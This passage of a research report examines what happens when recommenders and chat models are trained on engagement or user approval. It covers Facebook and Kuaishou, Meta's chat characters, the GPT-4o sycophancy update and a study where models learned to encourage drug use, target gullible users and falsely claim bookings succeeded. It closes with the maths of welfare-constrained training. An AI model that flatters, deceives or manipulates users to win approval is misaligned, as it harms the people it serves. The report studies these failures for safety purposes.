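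This solution no longer includes the minimum amounts Cᵢ. Kuaishou gave all the λᵢ the same value, and no step in training the main policy checked whether shares or comments stayed above a set level. The production system therefore penalized moving away from policies that were good at generating interactions. This penalty is weaker than the constraint in the original problem.

In the live test, the company used one interaction policy for shares, downloads and comments. The table shows changes relative to its existing ranking model.

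| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward with a Lagrange multiplier | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interaction policy alone | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method did better than the single reward on every measure, and Kuaishou fully launched it. But the researchers trained the models for only a couple of days and then tested them within one day, which is too short to learn anything about retention. Comments fell under all three methods. Under the two-stage method they fell by less than the 1% that the researchers treat as statistically significant, though the researchers attributed the fall to a natural trade-off with watch time.

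All of these constraints protect other kinds of engagement. Cai and colleagues justify them by arguing that likes, follows and shares reflect satisfaction, which is partly true. Comments are a weaker sign because they can come from annoyed people, as replies on X often seem to. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and shares three videos also helps to satisfy the constraints.

The signal closest to a complaint in their data was "hate", which users gave on 0.048% of views. In an offline simulation, the researchers compared several methods with a policy that imitated the existing recommendations. The single reward with multipliers increased hate by 28%, because more frequent signals outweighed the hate signal. The two-stage method reduced hate by 19%. A method that gave watch time no priority reduced it by 57% but lost 7.4% of watch time. The live test results don't include hate. If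 direct signs of harm are equally rare in conversations with an assistant, a standard constrained method could fail in the same way.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts that led friends and family to interact. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports both the public and the less public reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said at the time that research had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. The documents show that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and by fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

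Facebook ranked posts by meaningful interaction, which it measured with a points system. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article by Metz for CNN, gives the weights from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A text comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or word pieces, so a hostile comment could score as high as a kind one.

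Facebook based these numbers partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. But as the researcher Jenna Burrell told CNN, the note doesn't mention asking them about the content of posts or comments. Facebook also drew on experiments in which some posts were given extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the target measured engagement and was partly tuned to increase it.

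By that standard it worked for a while. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing a later internal note, reports that time spent viewing the News Feed rose. The two accounts may rely on different measures. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that the metric no longer helped increase the number of sessions.

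The evidence on welfare is mixed. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. However, one comparison in Cunningham and colleagues' review found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking. Another, a survey of 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If Facebook had been required not to lower users' well-being and had used this survey to check, the change would have passed.

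Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, a change too small for most experiments to detect. They also warn that a 1% average effect may be a 10% effect on a tenth of users.

Experiments of this kind also miss changes in what people post. Political parties and publishers learned what the new formula rewarded. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Users who still had the old ranking could see those posts too, so comparing the two groups would understate the harm.

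Facebook's data scientists proposed fixes, including no longer boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains. The company made this change for civic and health content in the spring of 2020. According to a memo, Zuckerberg was open that April to testing it more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was a metric Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being little more than two years earlier, and it had become a reason to reject a safeguard. A company that wants to constrain engagement by welfare would have to keep the welfare measure separate from any metric its teams are trying to increase.

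### Does quality win in the long run?

People may click on bad content at first but eventually leave the platform because of it. If so, a company that maximized engagement over a long enough period would choose good content anyway, and adding a welfare constraint would change little. The best public support for this possibility comes from two experiments described in Cunningham and colleagues' review.

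| Change | Early result | Later result | Origin of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked with fewer quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years | Internal documents and a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of the comparison group after three months | A YouTube executive, in a 2018 book |

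In both cases, the early result was misleading. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing, and at that point both companies would have concluded that lower quality was better for engagement. A welfare constraint could therefore help even a company that cared only about long-run engagement, by blocking changes whose harm to engagement appears after the test ends.

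But two reversals don't establish that quality and engagement generally converge. At Facebook, the terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements, which disappoint people as soon as they open them. Videos that people enjoy at the time and regret later are a harder case. The later results show that quality can increase engagement, but they also measure activity and watch time, so a person who keeps opening an app out of habit and is worse off for it would count as a success whether the test lasted two weeks or two years.

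Other long experiments show that ranking by engagement can keep its advantage for years. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often for as long as the experiments ran. In Twitter's experiment, which began in 2016, these users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These experiments don't settle the question either, because the standard feeds also included quality terms. In a 2020 experiment on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in the chronological feed than in the standard one.

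There is even less long-run evidence for survey-based ranking. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and the review found no clear public evidence. The Google experiment lasted a little over a month, and Kuaishou's test of its satisfaction question lasted a week.

Moehring and colleagues explain that companies rarely look further ahead because it takes a year to learn what keeps people for a year. Teams also have quarterly goals to meet, and a change that helps in the long run can look like a failure in its first weeks. Some companies keep holdout groups of users who don't get certain changes for months or years, but they seldom publish the results. Exceptions include Meta's experiment with users who saw no ads and Twitter's with users who had no personalized feed.

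The report recommends requiring platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish retention, survey results and measures of harm or benefit, and let an independent auditor check the results. The audit matters because a company can make its current product look good by neglecting the holdout group, for example by not retraining the models that serve it. Nearly all the evidence that quality benefits platforms comes from their own staff or from leaks, and a company has more reason to publicize an experiment if good content performed well in it.

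## What happens when a language model is trained on engagement or user approval?

Social media platforms used clicks and survey answers to choose among posts people had already written. Several companies have since used similar signals to shape models that write their own replies. Some signals record engagement, such as another message or a visit the next day, and others record approval, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A user can give one without the other. Someone who gets a good recipe may leave a heart and close the app, while a man who asks every night about his girlfriend's messages may come back for weeks without rating anything.

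### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its chat logs to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but conversations became up to 70% longer.

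In a separate 30-day test with new users, the company compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as rewarding continuation did. A company that optimizes for engagement therefore has to decide whether to prioritize conversation length or retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users who had very long conversations with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had fewer of them, while those who came back most often had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits Chai's result.

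### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

The most detailed public account of training for engagement is the CharacterFlywheel report by Nie and colleagues. Meta started from its own Llama 3.1 model and produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It opened the product to the public in July 2024, after the seventh. Each later version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Meta sampled recent conversations, filtered out unsafe and identifying material, and allowed no single character more than 3% of the sample.
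2. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. Meta trained reward models on their choices.
3. For each sampled prompt, one of Meta's models wrote several replies. If the best-scoring reply passed a set score, it became a training example. This procedure is called rejection sampling.
4. The chat model learned to imitate these examples and others, received small corrections for safety and style, and then went through reinforcement learning with the annotator-based reward model as the scorer.
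5. Candidates that passed Meta's internal checks went into a seven-day A/B test against the current version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

The table shows the results for the eight versions released after the launch. Breadth and depth are shown as changes from the version then in use. The win rate is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's reply to the same prompt. Meta calculated it on prompts from users' conversations and on prompts from internal testers' conversations.

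| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

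Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements in both breadth and depth. Their figures show six, because breadth fell under V8, though the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. Several of the smaller gains are also within the margin of error.

The gains came partly from pictures, as well as from better conversation. V9 let users ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. V10 let the model send pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main reason for that version's gain. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, also raised depth by 10.6%.

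The training weakened some other abilities. V7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline. Later versions recovered about half of that loss.

### How V12 failed

On user prompts, V12 had the highest win rate of any version over its predecessor, but users either spent less time on it or sent it fewer messages, depending on how Meta defined engagement depth. This is overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy measure until the outcome it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

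A reward model of this kind turns the scores of two replies, y₁ and y₂, into a prediction of which one an annotator would prefer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Meta's reward models were only moderately good at predicting which response annotators would choose. The one it trained at the end of 2024 picked the annotators' choice about 75% of the time when they had judged stored conversations, and 65% when they had chatted with the character themselves. On live chats collected after a reward model's training data ended, accuracy was between 50% and 55%, close to chance.

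Reinforcement learning makes this weakness worse. As the chat model changes, its replies differ increasingly from those the annotators compared. The reward model still scores them, but a high score may now reflect a feature that used to accompany engaging replies but doesn't make a reply engaging. There was a warning sign of this on the internal prompts, where the reward model scored V12's reply higher only 43.7% of the time. This suggests that the training had fitted the user prompts too closely.

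Meta responded with a rule of thumb that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for this limit is thin. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest breadth gain of all. V11 had also exceeded it, with good results. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. But V12 was the only failure among eight versions, so many rules would fit the results.

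V12 shows that a predictor of engagement can fail when a model is trained to score well on it, but it doesn't show that engagement harms users. Meta noticed the failure within a week because engagement is easy to count. If a predictor of user welfare failed in the same way, the A/B test would look fine unless the company also measured welfare independently of the predictor.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of the reward

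Meta wanted engagement, so it trained models to predict several signals of user behavior, including whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would leave a thumbs-up. In a small study, predictions of these two signals agreed well with the annotator-based reward model. Nie and colleagues still concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

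People often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it when the answer arrives, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scores long answers higher than useful questions. People also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to score flattery highly. The share of positive signals also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict them well from the kind of conversation alone. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

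The first two reasons concern thumbs-ups, and Nie and colleagues give less specific evidence against predicting continuation. They kept both predictors for ranking replies in rejection sampling, where a flawed predictor can only choose among a few replies that a model has already written. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep moving the model toward whatever the predictor overrates.

Fixing the reward may not be enough, either. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them could not raise the score. The chat model's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier turns. A habit of reassurance could probably spread the same way.

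### What Meta didn't measure

Nie and colleagues describe Meta's product as centered on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but none of the metrics listed in their appendix for all 15 versions tracks user welfare. The metrics cover engagement, win rates, reply style, unnecessary refusals, broken character instructions, whether the model answers in the user's language, and standard benchmarks. None measures dependence or sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given because it pleases the user. Nobody appears to have asked users whether they regretted the time they spent.

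The metric on the list closest to welfare is positive sentiment, which rose from 47% of replies in V1 to 63% in V8. But it measures the tone of the characters' replies, and users can be unhappy even when those replies are cheerful. Meta also counted fewer "preachy" replies as progress, and the share that an automated judge rated as free of preaching rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. This may have been a real improvement, since many people dislike being lectured by a chatbot. However, the same judge might rate a reply as preachy if it told the man to stop asking about the text messages and talk to his girlfriend.

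Meta's results show that repeated training can raise engagement, at least over a week. The published data can't establish whether users were better off, worse off or unaffected.

### Training on hearts

Another team at Meta did put a user signal directly into the reward, for the general assistant Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reaction, which users give to about 0.1% of replies. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They fixed the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. Each resulting version of the assistant answered at least a million prompts from real users.

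| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

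A company can't treat continuation and approval as interchangeable training signals, even if both go along with retention. Chai's conversations got longer when it rewarded continuation, but training on approval gave Meta a model that tried to end conversations. In Meta's data, users with a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That comparison is between users, who differ in many ways, and Han and colleagues don't report whether the heart-trained versions brought more people back.

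To stop the repeated goodbyes, they suggest optimizing for hearts while requiring the helpfulness score to stay high, instead of optimizing the weighted sum. This is the same kind of objective as engagement under a welfare constraint, with hearts replacing engagement and helpfulness replacing welfare. They leave testing it to future work.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

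The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the company adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.92 to 0.87. If it raises the weight to 0.5, the flattering reply does, 1.05 to 1.00, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the primary reward.

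OpenAI had also used people's approval in earlier training. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

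OpenAI considered engagement when choosing which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers created many candidates and tested a handful on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy at the time. The company weighed good results from users against the impressions of a few experts and released HH. Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal and got the reply that the idea had potential.

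People in the test liked a version that the public complained about. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy praise for a few days and then find it grating. Or most users may not have minded, and the critics may have been louder. The published accounts don't include data that would settle the question.

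Withdrawing HH didn't solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because an older one would have lacked recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH can hardly explain most of them, because it was available for only a few days. The cases also can't show how often ChatGPT made someone worse.

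GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used it every day. Their attachment is good evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't show whether the model helped them, because people can also be attached to things that don't help them.

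The update is weaker evidence about engagement than about approval. Ratings shaped the training and return visits helped to select the version, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The case is more useful for deciding how to measure a welfare constraint. HH would have passed a requirement that users be at least as satisfied as before, if OpenAI had measured satisfaction by thumbs-ups or side-by-side choices. The warning came from people who had talked to the model and compared it with what OpenAI wanted it to be. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

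### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users, because researchers can't ethically train a model on real people to see whether it learns to harm them. The main model trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also generated the simulated users' follow-up messages and ratings, except in one group of situations, where GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained the model to produce more replies like those in the best and fewer like those in the worst. They then repeated the process with the updated model. An earlier version of the paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge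 when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), reports about 30 kinds of situation and 128,000 different openings.

The situations belonged to four groups, and harmful behavior appeared in all of them, often within a few rounds.

| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
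| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Good experiences after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, the trained model told a chef recovering from addiction that a small dose of heroin was a great idea before a food critic's visit. It gave this advice without being instructed to. During training, it had by chance produced some slightly more supportive replies, which the simulated users rated highly, and repeated training amplified this tendency.

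Most real people wouldn't reward that reply, so the researchers ran a version of the first situation in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. To see why, suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.2, while the 2% rate good advice 0.4 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

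| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214 |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

The targeted policy has a slightly higher average than the others. To follow it, the model has to recognize the 2%. In this experiment it could, because it saw a summary of each user's history that revealed traits such as gullibility or independence. In further tests, where half the users rewarded harmful replies, the model could also learn to tell users apart from subtle differences in the first message or from their reaction to an earlier reply, though this was sometimes harder. Assistants that remember past conversations have similar information about real people.

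The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior when users discussed their problems. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting harmful models. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the difference in scores disappeared.

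The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and training against the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no variant worked best in every case. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and more often discouraged people from booking. When one user was considering a film festival, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. GPT-4o-mini missed many replies like this. In conversations about drugs or politics, it caught most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

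These experiments show what behavior training can produce if some users reward it. They can't show how many real users would reward it, since the researchers chose situations where they expected problems and wrote the instructions for the simulated raters. They also don't measure engagement, because the simulated users rated replies but never decided whether to come back the next day. Training on longer conversations (up to ten turns) was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

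Meta's experiment with hearts is a partial check with real people. Its model became bubbly and said goodbye too often, which is far milder than recommending heroin. Unlike the main simulation, the experiment also rewarded helpfulness and safety separately. But Han and colleagues looked at average scores and read sample conversations, which probably would not reveal behavior aimed at one user in fifty.

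### Sycophancy before approval training

User approval may not be the only source of sycophancy in these cases, so a company might not avoid it by ignoring thumbs-ups. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim, that models become sycophantic when they learn from preferences between pairs of replies. They studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. At each stage, the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's stated opinions, and validated users who asked for advice.

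Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. After learning to imitate example responses, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy also came from the imitation stage.

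This finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the preference data for these models didn't come from a live product being tuned on its own users' ratings, and OpenAI describes approval as amplifying sycophancy, not creating it. But if the reference policy already agrees with people too readily, the standard training objective's penalty for moving away from that policy will help preserve the habit, and the welfare constraint will have to counteract the penalty.

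## How is a welfare constraint written and enforced in training?

Meta's researchers suggested training for heart reactions while keeping helpfulness high, but they did not test this. A company that wanted to train for engagement while keeping user welfare high could start from the theory in Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Since 2023, researchers have been adapting that theory to language models, mostly to limit harmful replies.

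### Constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation in which the next one arises. For an assistant, it has these parts:

- The state s is everything the assistant has to go on, including the conversation so far and whatever it remembers of earlier ones.
- The action a is its reply.
- The transition probabilities describe what may happen next. The user might write back, close the app or return the following night.
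- The reward g(s, a) is the engagement that results from the reply.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything in the user's history that matters. An assistant without memory can't distinguish the man's fortieth question about his girlfriend from his first.

A constrained process adds another quantity, here the welfare w(s, a), and a limit on its total:

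maximize G(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to W(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≥ τ

The sums run over successive replies t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later replies count for less. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses this form for language models, with harmlessness in place of welfare. It sets no limit on the number of replies because people may keep coming back. Most other researchers set an upper limit on a cost instead of a lower limit on welfare. The two constraints are the same if the cost is minus the welfare.

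### The price of welfare

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single number. The Lagrangian method combines the objective and the constraint into one:

L(π, λ) = G(π) + λ · (W(π) − τ)

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. If welfare is below τ, the bracket is negative and raising λ lowers L without limit, so a policy that breaks the constraint can't be the solution. If welfare is above τ, λ falls to zero and only engagement counts. When meeting the constraint requires giving up some engagement, λ settles above zero and welfare ends up exactly at τ.

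Suppose an assistant can reply in three styles, and average welfare must be at least 0.5. The numbers are invented. The last three columns show each style's combined score, engagement + λ × welfare, for different values of the multiplier λ.

| Style | Engagement | Welfare | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Warm | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
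| Flattering | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.80 |

An assistant that always flattered would have the highest engagement but break the constraint. One that was always warm would satisfy it with 0.1 to spare, which leaves room for some flattery. If p is the share of warm replies and the rest are flattering, welfare is exactly at the floor when:

0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so 0.8p = 0.7 and p = 0.875

A mix of 87.5% warm and 12.5% flattering replies has an engagement of 0.875 × 1.4 + 0.125 × 2.0 = 1.475. Concise replies have higher welfare than warm ones, so they can be combined with more flattering replies. But a mix of 70% concise and 30% flattering replies, which also has an average welfare of 0.5, has an engagement of only 1.3.

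For the best policy to use both warm and flattering replies, the two must have the same combined score. Otherwise, using more of the higher-scoring style would improve L. This determines the multiplier:

1.4 + 0.6λ = 2.0 − 0.2λ, so λ = 0.75

No other mix that satisfies the constraint has higher engagement. At λ = 0.75, no style scores above 1.85, so L is at most 1.85 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.475 for any policy. If a policy satisfies the constraint, its engagement can't exceed L, so it can't exceed 1.475.

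The multiplier is the amount of engagement lost per unit of added welfare. If the company raised the floor from 0.5 to 0.6, it would have to use only warm replies, and engagement would fall from 1.475 to 1.4. That is a loss of 0.075, or 0.75 per unit of welfare. Above 0.6, the company would have to replace warm replies with concise ones, and the multiplier would rise to 2. With the floor at 0.5, one reply in eight leaves the user worse off, which the constraint permits because it applies only to average welfare.

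No mix of these styles has an average welfare above 0.8, so a floor of 0.9 would be impossible to meet and the multiplier would rise forever. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which requires at least one policy that clears the floor by some margin ξ. If that policy's engagement is G₀ and the highest possible engagement under the constraint is G*, the correct multiplier can't exceed (G* − G₀)/ξ. In the example, always being concise clears the floor by 0.3, so the bound is (1.475 − 1.0)/0.3, or about 1.58. If a company knows such a policy, it can cap the multiplier. A multiplier that stays at the cap suggests that training can't find a policy that meets the floor, even though one exists.

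### One round of training

In practice, nobody can list the possible replies and solve for the best mix. Primal-dual training improves the policy and the multiplier in turn, usually in rounds like this:

1. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. One scoring model estimates the engagement g of each reply, and another estimates its welfare w.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies with a high g + λw more likely, usually with a KL penalty.
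4. The training program sets λ to λ + η(τ − Ŵ), or to zero if the result is negative. Here Ŵ is the average welfare score in the batch, and η is the step size.

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for shortening a model's reasoning without much loss of accuracy. In every round, the new model and the reference model answer the same questions, and the new model's accuracy may not fall more than a set tolerance below the reference model's. If a company compared user welfare under the new and previous versions of its assistant in this way, it would need to measure only the difference, not welfare on an absolute scale.

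The next table shows the results of this loop for the three styles. λ starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the policy is assumed to switch completely to the best-scoring style in each round. The tie at 0.75 goes to the warm style.

| Round | λ | Style | Welfare | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Flattering | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Flattering | −0.2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Flattering | −0.2 | 1.05 |
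| 4–10 | 1.05, falling to 0.75 | Warm | 0.6 | 0.05 lower each round |
| 11 | 0.70 | Flattering | −0.2 | 1.05 |

From round 4 on, the loop repeats seven warm rounds and one flattering round. The average over the cycle is exactly the mix of 87.5% warm and 12.5% flattering, but the policy in each round is all warm or all flattering. If the company stopped training after round 11, it would release an assistant that always flattered, even though the average over rounds 4 to 11 met the constraint.

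Real training changes the policy in small steps, which makes the swings milder. The KL penalty helps too. For a given λ, it gives the best policy the form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (g(y) + λw(y)) / β )

If the reference policy π₀ uses the three styles equally and β is 0.1, the solution is a single stable policy with 76% warm, 15% flattering and 9% concise replies, a multiplier of about 0.95 and engagement of 1.45. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives a policy of this exponential form and uses it to search for one number, λ, instead of searching over all possible policies.

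The mathematical guarantees apply to policies represented as lists of probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes a finite set of states and actions and a policy that can represent any probabilities. A language model instead computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so training it on one prompt changes its behavior on others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swings during training by having the updates to both the policy and the multiplier anticipate the next step, so that the final policy converges, not only the average policy over training.

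### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine this method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chat model on people's preferences. The training maximized helpfulness under a limit on harm. Crowdworkers labeled each response safe or unsafe after checking it for 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech and privacy violations. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

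The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, by minimizing a loss with two parts:

−log σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − log σ( s · C(response) )

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Rankings alone don't determine which score counts as zero, because adding 10 to every score would leave the differences unchanged. The labels set the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful responses above it and those of harmless ones below it. A threshold on welfare would need the same kind of reference point. If annotators only say which of two conversations was better for the user, the resulting scores can't show whether either left the user better off than no conversation.

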